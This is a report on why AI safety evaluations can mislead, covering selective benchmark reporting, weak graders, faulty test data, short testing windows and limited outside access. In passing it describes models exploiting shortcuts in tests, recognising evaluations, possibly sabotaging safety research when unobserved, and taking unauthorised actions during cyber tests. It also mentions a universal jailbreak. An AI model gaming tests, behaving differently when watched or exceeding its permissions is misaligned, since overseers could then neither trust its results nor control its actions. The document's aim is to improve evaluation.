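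If LMArena's estimate is even roughly right, Maverick probably fell from second place to about 32nd mainly because Meta had submitted one model and released another, with luck in the votes explaining little of the drop. LMArena also said in its response that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Maverick entry. Willison thought LMArena had missed the study's most interesting point. He argued that if companies can withdraw their worse results unseen, they have a strong incentive to game the ranking, and everyone else loses useful information about how well those companies are doing.

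LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a published limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores.

### What Meta's staff knew and whether a deadline mattered

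Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the episode in a Financial Times interview as he left the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

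LeCun's account is valuable testimony from a senior employee, and it describes a wider practice than the single leaderboard entry Meta had explained to The Verge. Kahn likewise writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores on particular benchmarks. But LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama, and he left after public disagreements about the company's direction. His account is good evidence of what senior people at Meta came to believe, but it is less reliable on who chose which version for which test.

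There is some evidence that Meta was under pressure to release the model. The Verge cites a report by The Information that Meta had repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations, which were especially high after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The anonymous post also mentions a deadline. But the postponements show that Meta's managers could move the date when they were dissatisfied. Asked why the release had come on a Saturday, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready." Public evidence suggests that Meta badly wanted a competitive score, but it does not show that a launch date led anyone to submit the special version.

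### How much choosing the best score adds

A simplified example shows how selection can mislead even when nobody alters a result. Imagine that a team has ten variants of a model, all equally good, and that each would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. The team gives each variant 500 questions. Scores will differ by chance, and the usual size of that chance variation is the standard error:

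√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The highest of ten independent results that follow a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is about 2.8 points here. So if the true accuracy is 80%, the team will report about 82.8% for its highest-scoring variant. Every answer in that run is genuine, and the team may believe that it has found its best model.

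In a safety test, the team looks for the lowest failure rate instead of the highest score. If each variant gave harmful answers to 20% of 500 requests in the long run, the arithmetic would be the same, and the best-looking variant would show about 17.2%. Failure rates are often much lower than this, which makes the distortion proportionally larger. A variant with a true failure rate of 2% fails ten times in 500 requests on average. The luckiest of ten such variants fails only five or six times, so the reported failure rate is little more than half the true one.

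Choosing the best-scoring variant can also help a model meet a release threshold. Suppose the developer will release a model only if it fails on at most 1% of the requests, which allows five failures. The table shows what happens as the team tests more variants, all equally safe.

| Variants tested | Average best accuracy (true value 80%) | Average lowest failure rate (true value 2%) | Chance that at least one variant meets the 1% limit |
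|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 2.0% | 7% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 1.3% | 29% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 1.1% | 49% |

A variant that is twice as dangerous as the limit allows would pass about one time in 15. With ten such variants, the team has an almost even chance of finding one that passes.

These figures are for variants whose errors are independent. But the same questions tend to be difficult for all variants of one model, and the variants are usually tested on the same 500 questions, so their scores rise and fall together. If half of the chance variation were common to all ten, the gain in accuracy would shrink from 2.8 points to about 1.9. Real variants also differ in quality, so the top scorer may well be one of the better ones, but the example covers only the part of the improvement that comes from luck.

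A team can remove the part of the score due to luck with little extra work by testing the chosen variant again on new questions. The lucky variant in the safety example would then fail about 2% of the time, like the rest. The team has to retest regardless of the first result, because repeating only the tests that went badly also selects for luck. If it has no time for a second test, it can at least report how many variants it tried.

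Developers can also select scores cautiously, as Anthropic did when it reported the highest dangerous-capability scores from any snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. Reporting the highest score would be misleading on a test of refusals, where a higher score makes the model look safer. Before relying on a figure, a reader needs to know how many results the developer chose from and which result it would have preferred.

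### How often anyone reports the uncertainty

Readers could allow for chance more easily if developers published margins of error. On a 500-question test with a score near 80%, the usual 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. If two models are tested on separate sets of 500 questions, a gap of less than about five points could easily be luck. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models.

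Other careful checks are also uncommon. Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues (2024), in *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices*, analysed 195 research articles, surveyed 47 of their authors and interviewed 14 influential researchers. Most articles measured model performance, such as accuracy. At most 20% used each of manual validation, evaluation in specific scenarios and human experts, although the researchers commonly named these as good practice. Academic authors must satisfy peer reviewers and usually have no product to launch, so commercial deadlines alone cannot explain the lack of rigour.

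Companies' launch materials often leave out even more. In early September 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models within about a week. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) wrote that he did not believe Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for coding tasks with many steps, even though the published scores suggested it was ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The companies had given very little information about their prompts, tools and surrounding software, or about how they had sampled the models' answers. Margins of error would not have made the scores comparable, because they cover only chance variation within one setup, not differences between tests that companies run under the same name.

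An ordinary margin of error does not correct for selection either, because it is calculated as if the winning score were the only one the team had seen. In the example with ten equal variants, a 95% margin around the best score would exclude the true accuracy more than 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

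## Building test data and graders: how early shortcuts carry forward

A margin of error also assumes that the test items are sound and that the grader marked every answer correctly. Staff make or choose both before they have a score, and a mistake at that stage affects every later run of the test. Researchers at Google named the wider pattern a "data cascade," in which an early, neglected problem in data causes compounding harms downstream.

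### What practitioners said about data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020 for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). Twenty-three worked in India or mainly on Indian projects, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. They were engineers, start-up founders and academics building systems for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, road safety, credit assessment and protecting wildlife from poachers. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

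The most common kind of cascade, which 54.7% described, began when a team trained a model on clean data and then used it in messy conditions. In one case, wind moved a traffic camera slightly and the system stopped detecting violations. In another, a drop of oil blurred a medical image in a way that a model could mistake for cancer. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years.

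Among the participants, 43.4% described cascades that began when technical staff made decisions that needed someone else's expertise. One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, and learned from patrollers only after deployment that its data left out most of the attacks. Another trained a model on insurers' past claim decisions, 10% to 15% of which were wrong, and could not go back and correct them.

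Conflicting incentives caused trouble for 32.1%. Nurses, patrollers and farmers often had to collect data on top of their ordinary jobs for little or no extra pay. One health worker in India had stopped making the effort, telling a start-up founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month however good the data was. Poor documentation affected 20.8%. A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format without understanding the context. An aquaculture team rescued a large part of a rare dataset because someone had written down the time of a lunch break.

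### Why the problems stayed hidden

Teams mostly judged their data by how well the finished model scored. That score measures how well the model fits the dataset, so it can be high even when the dataset represents the world poorly. The poaching model could have predicted every attack in a held-out part of the records and still been useless to the patrollers, because the training and held-out parts were missing the same attacks.

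Practitioners also had little reason to look for problems in their data. The study's title comes from a participant working on healthcare in India, and others agreed that new models brought publications and jobs while nobody tracked improvements to data. Clients expected "magic", and some teams tuned their models to look good in demonstrations. Participants said deadlines and money were among the things that kept them from improving their data, and some said they rushed because of the race to market. Sambasivan and colleagues do not report how many people blamed deadlines, so the study supports time pressure as one cause among several.

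The teams with the fewest cascades checked their data at each step, ran their models often, worked closely with subject experts and kept clear records. The researchers thought teams could avoid most cascades if they had resources such as money, accessible experts and "relaxed time constraints". In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (2021), a summary for a general audience, Sambasivan also called for standard measures of data quality and for employers to reward people who maintain datasets.

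The percentages are based on how the researchers classified participants' reports. The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching anyone work, and they recruited partly through personal contacts, so 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general. The interviews predate products built on today's large language models, and only five participants worked on language.

Most of the examples concern data for training a model, whereas a safety evaluation depends on data for testing one. A sound test may reveal that bad training data has made a model worse, but if the test data itself is bad, a team may have no other way to discover the mistake.

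### Follow-up studies of language-model work

Two later studies suggest that the habits behind data cascades persist. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten people at Google, including one who specialised in unsafe and sensitive content. All ten named data quality as a challenge, but they disagreed on what it meant, and all of them checked data by scanning examples in a spreadsheet. One evaluator would "read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle". A participant who refined models said their side assumed the data team had fixed everything, and looked at the data only if the trained model seemed wrong. Another participant said of datasets with many contributing teams that "nobody really reviews it because you can't".

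For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. Individual teams owned a data source, a model or a check, but nobody owned the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. One product owner described studying 10,000 crashes before realising that the worst ones were missing, because a severe impact destroys the recording equipment.

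Some of these teams used models to find bad data because people could not read it all. An engineer flagged any sequence on which a trained model did unusually badly and sent it back for relabelling. This found many errors, but the model had learned from similar labels, so it missed the kinds of errors they had in common. Gopinath and colleagues found such problems even in mature organisations, so inexperience is a less convincing explanation than it might have been in 2020.

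### How a cascade could run through a safety evaluation

No published study follows a data cascade through a frontier laboratory's safety evaluation from start to finish. The evidence that one could occur is indirect and comes from these interviews and from errors researchers have documented at individual steps.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model gives harmful medical advice. The policy team hasn't decided whether a wrong dose followed by "ask your doctor" counts. With a launch approaching, colleagues write the test items in a few days, and most are obvious requests. They give the grader the same vague definition and try it on a few blatant examples, which it marks correctly. It then passes many of the subtler harmful answers, so the reported rate is too low. A manager who sees only that rate approves the release, even though each person acted reasonably on what the previous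 one handed over.

Studies define a harmful answer differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the grader had to decide whether an answer was useful for causing harm. A recipe that doesn't work would be harmful under the first rule and safe under the second, so a 2.5% limit would mean different things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague instructions make model graders inconsistent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance,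 but better at spotting explicit violence.

Test items can have simple faults. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that dozens of items in each of four test sets built from text-based games contained unfilled placeholders where a name or number should have been. Other faults survive expert review. OpenAI had three software engineers check each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it published in 2024. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4%. Those faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, gave a lower estimate of 5% to 10% for the share of invalid tasks, but noted that a looser or stricter reading would change the figure.

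OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. These benchmarks measure ability, but OpenAI uses such results in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified caused correct solutions to fail. A test with that fault would make a model look safer than it was if a developer used it to show that the model lacked a dangerous skill.

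A scoring rule can also make an unwilling model look incapable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at cybersecurity tasks. One model did not engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. It kept submitting an apology as its answer, in transcripts roughly 800 messages long, and the scoring program recorded each attempt as a failure. The institute called this a serious fault because it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried. Staff found the problem by reading transcripts, and the pass rate alone would not have revealed it.

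Automated construction sometimes goes better. For *ATBench* (2026), a set of recorded agent behaviour, five graduate students checked every item after automatic filtering. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only five items but corrected 165 finer labels, such as the type of harm. A team could reasonably trust the automated process for the overall rate of unsafe behaviour while distrusting its breakdown by cause.

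### How often graders are wrong

Many published safety rates depend on model graders, partly because experts are scarce and models are far cheaper than people. For the *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*, for example, OpenAI used model graders to measure disallowed content. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that their best grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, though typical errors across the graders ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points.

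For harmful answers in particular, graders' accuracy varies widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 outputs. A classifier trained for the purpose caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three general-purpose models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. Those three were small, and a laboratory would probably use something better. They rarely flagged harmless answers, so a developer who checked only the flagged answers would have thought them excellent. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tested a cruder grader, a program that looks for set phrases. It labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

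Other graders make the opposite mistake and flag harm that isn't there. For *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a person checked 855 pairs of answers for harm caused by an agent's stored memory. The grader had found all 81 real cases but had also flagged 80 that were not real. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a grader flagged 6,642 answers to adversarial prompts as harmful, and by the paper's counts people agreed about only 1,437 of them. Grader error can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and a hurried team will not know which unless someone has checked the grader's labels.

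None of these audits connects an error to a specific release decision, and few report whether the test's builders were short of time. OpenAI's two benchmarks suggest that a lot can go wrong without any obvious rush. But the audits do show errors common and large enough to change whether a model meets a limit.

### What a weak grader does to a reported rate

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 3% of test requests, and that the developer will release it only if the measured rate is no more than 2.5%. The grader catches 70% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. The reported rate will be

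3% × 0.70 = 2.1%,

and the model passes. In a test with 10,000 answers, 300 are harmful, of which the grader flags 210 and misses 90. Asking more questions does not help, since a test ten times as large would also give about 2.1%, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong figure.

Rates of this size are realistic. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of requests that violated Anthropic's policies, so about 1.24% of its responses were harmful.

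If the grader also raises false alarms, the calculation needs another term:

reported rate = (true rate × catch rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate).

The table applies this to a model whose true rate is 3%.

| Share of harmful answers caught | No false alarms | False alarms on 0.5% of harmless answers | False alarms on 1% of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
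| 70% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 17% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

If the grader catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the reported rate is almost right, but only because 97 false alarms happen to offset 90 misses. On a test with few harmful answers, even a small false-alarm rate can greatly affect the reported rate. The grader for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, it would report a true rate of 3% as 39%. Its designers tuned it to miss few hazards, warn against treating its absolute rates as precise, and grade each system against a fixed reference instead.

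Overall agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how well a grader catches failures. The grader that catches 70% of them and raises no false alarms agrees with a perfect human reviewer on 99.1% of the 10,000 answers, but a grader that passed every answer would still agree on 97%.

A developer who knows both error rates can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

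true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives 2.1% ÷ 0.70 = 3%, so the model fails. The developer can learn the two error rates only by having people label some answers.

### What a hand-checked sample would have found

Checking only the answers a grader flagged cannot show how many it missed. If reviewers read the 210 answers that the grader flagged, they will agree with every flag and may conclude that the grader is perfect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged answers, because reading the others would have used up the budget on refusals, so its data is good evidence about false alarms but not about how much the first grader missed.

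Reviewers need to read answers that the grader passed. In the example, 90 of these 9,790 answers are harmful, so a random sample of 300 would contain about three harmful ones. If the reviewers found three, the best estimate of the harmful share of all 10,000 answers would be 3.1%, with a 95% range of roughly 2.3% to 4.9%. The developer could then no longer claim that the model was under the limit, although the result would not prove that it was over.

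The time and cost depend on the length of the answers. If each takes three minutes and two people label every one independently, the sample takes each person 15 hours, or about two working days, and costs $3,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The sample also has a 6% chance of containing no harmful answer, which would not settle whether the model meets the limit either. When the reported rate is this close to the limit, reviewers would have to read about 730 passed answers and find nothing wrong before the developer could be 95% confident that the model met it, which would take two people nearly a working week.

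A quicker check is to give the grader 100 answers that people have agreed are harmful, perhaps from a helpful-only version of the model. If the grader caught 70, the corrected rate would be roughly 2.6% to 3.5%, all of which is over the limit. Two people could label the 100 answers in about five hours each, weeks before the final snapshot exists.

This method has a weakness, because a helpful-only model may give more blatant answers than the release candidate. Suppose the grader caught 85% of those. The corrected rate would be 2.1% ÷ 0.85, or 2.47%, and the model would pass again. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this kind of borrowed correction, which does the most damage when the grader is weak. The safest plan is to prepare the harmful set early and keep two days at the end for reading answers from the release candidate.

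These are modest amounts of work for short answers, and academic teams have labelled 185, 596 and 855 items or pairs for single papers. Agent transcripts take much longer to check. Many of the UK AI Security Institute's ran to more than 10,000 words. At about 40 minutes each, one person would need 200 hours to read 300 of that length. Using another model to look for errors can fail unpredictably. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, model judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels in one collection and almost none in another.

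Hand-checking also cannot make up for a vague definition of harm. If reviewers have not been told whether a wrong dose with a disclaimer counts as harmful, they may pass the same answers the grader passed, and the sample will then appear to confirm the 2.1% figure.

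## Running the tests in the time allowed: what is shortened or dropped

Whether a team can spend several days checking its grader by hand depends on its testing window, the time between receiving a version of the model worth testing and the launch. Developers do not consistently publish the length of these windows, so most of what outsiders know comes from two newspaper investigations, scattered dates in system cards and the reports of outside testers.

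### How long the windows have been

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into one week that spring. Three anonymous sources said that some of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also anonymous, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete them.

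The team had expected the problem, and in April the representative and the company's leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Staff held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The plan was a good way to prepare for an alarming result, because OpenAI could keep its launch date without releasing the worrying model, but it offered no protection against a danger that a week of testing was too short to reveal. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and that it would allow more time in future.

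Nine months later, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testing periods had become much shorter. According to the summary in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports six months of testing for GPT-4, released in 2023, and days for o3. Windows Central adds that GPT-4's testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to one person familiar with it. Using the methods of that time, testers with only a few days would have missed them.

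The contrast between six months and a few days is less exact than it sounds, because people can measure a model's testing window in several ways. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published dates with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but did not state how long any of them had with the model. Outside red teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release, although the tests the Post described took a week. METR spent three weeks on o3, so at least one outside group had more than a few days.

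The table shows some of the windows that miclchen found, with a more recent one from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
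| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These figures show that outside testers usually have between a few days and three weeks, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The figures do not show a steady decline, and the testers were doing different jobs. METR, for example, ran only a few tests of its own in its ten days with Mythos 5.1. For many other models, nobody has disclosed how long testers had.

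Launch dates can move. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's systems had recently hacked other companies, and 15 state attorneys general had warned that the company might have broken the law. Because the delay followed these events, it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if its own testers privately asked for two more weeks.

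### What computing power can speed up

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it was still prioritising safety, through automated tools and tests of "near final" models. The argument about automation is reasonable, though whether it holds depends on the test. If a program can do in an afternoon what took people a month in 2022, a company can shorten the testing period without losing any evidence.

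Testers can finish most benchmarks sooner by running many copies of the model at once. If a test has 3,000 separate items and each takes ten minutes, one copy would need almost three weeks of continuous running, but 100 copies would finish in five hours. Long agent tasks benefit less, because each step depends on the one before. Extra machines let testers run more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes just as long.

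Teams can barely speed up trials with human participants. In one of Anthropic's trials for Opus 4.6, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to plan new biological procedures, some with the model and some with only the internet. Several experts then graded each plan. Recruiting more people would have made the result more precise, but each participant would still have needed the three days.

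In a second trial, experts worked out a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic had run the same exercise with earlier models but had not always allowed the same amount of time.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 | 0.61 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its weapons threshold, citing the finding that participants did slightly worse with it than with Opus 4.5. But they also had a day less, and results across the three trials improved with the time allowed. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the differences. The trials cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the extra day, so they are poor evidence that Opus 4.6 was less helpful. The conclusion that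 it fell short of the threshold is better supported, because 6.6 failures is still far above 1.8, the average below which Anthropic would have been concerned.

People also need time to read what a model did. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Without this review, the estimate would have overstated the model's capabilities, so rushing an evaluation does not always make a model look safer.

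Some evidence comes only from using a model for a while. Anthropic considered its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than that for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. A company can gather this experience faster by giving more employees the model sooner, but that exposes its own systems to a model it has barely tested. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models had to pass before internal use, so at least one test takes place well before launch.

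Teams also drop tests for reasons unrelated to time. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. Skipping them lost little, since a test that every new model passes can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. More seriously, some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons, according to a Financial Times report repeated by City AM. OpenAI had not abandoned such work. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released after the newspaper's report.

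### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose testers try to get a harmful answer from a model *n* times and never succeed. The model may still fail occasionally, and the number of trials determines how high its failure rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

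*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a model that received a million such requests could give up to 1,000 harmful answers.

An automated test can run 3,000 trials in an afternoon, as in the example above, but expert red teaming is much slower. If each attempt takes an expert half a day, 12 experts can make 120 attempts in a working week. If none of them produces anything harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful output is 2.5%. The same experts would need 125 working days, or about half a working year, to make 3,000 attempts.

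Adding trials in a hurry may not help much. Suppose a team writes 30 requests and has a program reword each one 100 times. If the model treats every version of a request alike, the team has only 30 independent trials. Even if it sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. In three days of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found no case of Opus 4.6 sabotaging safety research, according to a summary in Anthropic's system card. The institute warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident it would not be caught. More trials would help detect rare sabotage, but not sabotage by a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. When the institute asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was an evaluation, the model chose correctly 80% of the time.

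### How hard testers try to draw out an ability

A capability test can also mislead if testers have little time for elicitation. One test asks a model to make low-level computer code run faster. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a best speed-up of 190 times with the standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. The model therefore seemed able to do slightly less than a day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one. Both results were above the test's threshold of 100, but if Anthropic had set it at 300, a team with time for only the standard scaffold would have reported that the model was below it.

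A larger computing budget can have a similar effect. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that testers should present such a score as the result of a particular setup, not as the limit of what the model can do. It calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", and that standard applies equally to a developer's own tests.

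A company can buy more tokens, but improving the prompt and tools used in a test also takes time, because someone has to read the failed attempts, make changes and run the test again. If each round takes a day, a tester with three days gets three rounds. People who want to misuse the model after its release can keep trying for months and can copy whatever works for others.

OpenAI now gives outside testers advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This should save them several days of work, but they then start from the developer's idea of a good setup. A tester with enough time would try that setup and then build another.

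### Testing an earlier version

Anthropic ran its red teaming and uplift trials for Opus 4.6 on an earlier, helpful-only snapshot, as it later did for Mythos 5.1. Its stated reason for Opus 4.6 was the tests' "longer time requirement". Further training can change a model's knowledge, how well it uses tools, how often it refuses requests, and whether it detects that it is being tested.

Anthropic compared the snapshots on automated tests and was confident that the earlier one had similar dangerous abilities to the later one. This check is useful because a large improvement in biology would probably have appeared in the scores. But automated tests miss some abilities that matter, such as noticing a user's mistake, which is why Anthropic runs trials with people. Similar scores cannot show that those abilities stayed the same.

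It is better to give testers both an early version and the final one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3 had received early snapshots and the final launch candidates. They could do the slow work on the snapshots and repeat part of it on the launch candidates. However, the repeat needs enough trials to support the claim being made. If testers see no failures in 3,000 trials of the early version and none in 300 of the final one, they can put the early version's failure rate below 0.1%, but the 300 trials alone only let them put the rate for the version customers will use below 1%.

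A developer may also change the safeguards around a model shortly before launch. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The institute could not test that version properly, so it could not confirm the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, which is slightly too strong because OpenAI had results from outside red teamers.

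### What outside testers receive and when

OpenAI says it gives outside testers early snapshots of its models, selected results from its own evaluations and, when a test requires it, versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations have also had access to a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, which may reveal that it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI offers to pay all these testers, and payment never depends on their findings. Testers sign confidentiality agreements and need OpenAI's approval for what they publish about the assessment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks.

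A few weeks may be enough time to run existing tests but not to develop new ones. Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published a statement, written jointly with Apollo, that this testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Reporting only that Apollo had found no egregious misbehaviour would have misled readers, even though it was true.

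Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need white-box access, the ability to examine and alter a model's internal workings. This could help them study how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. Evaluators would probably also need more time for testing, because these methods are harder to prepare than a set of questions.

Outside testing can begin before a model is finished. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which repeats an announcement by OpenAI, reports that the UK institute began testing biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week, and when the institute found a weakness, OpenAI could strengthen the safeguard and have it tested again. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),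 METR assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than one model before its launch. METR had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had in earlier work of this kind.

External testing depends on companies agreeing to it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one interviewee says companies give testers short windows and limited access because testers "have to stay on their good side". Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its September release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by models during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused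 some external cybersecurity evaluations while it tightened its controls. The pause may explain the decision, but Ticong found no public explanation. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, so a lack of time is unlikely to be the whole reason. The institute can still test the model if Anthropic gives it access later, but its findings will come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

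## Workarounds: when a makeshift method still gives sound evidence

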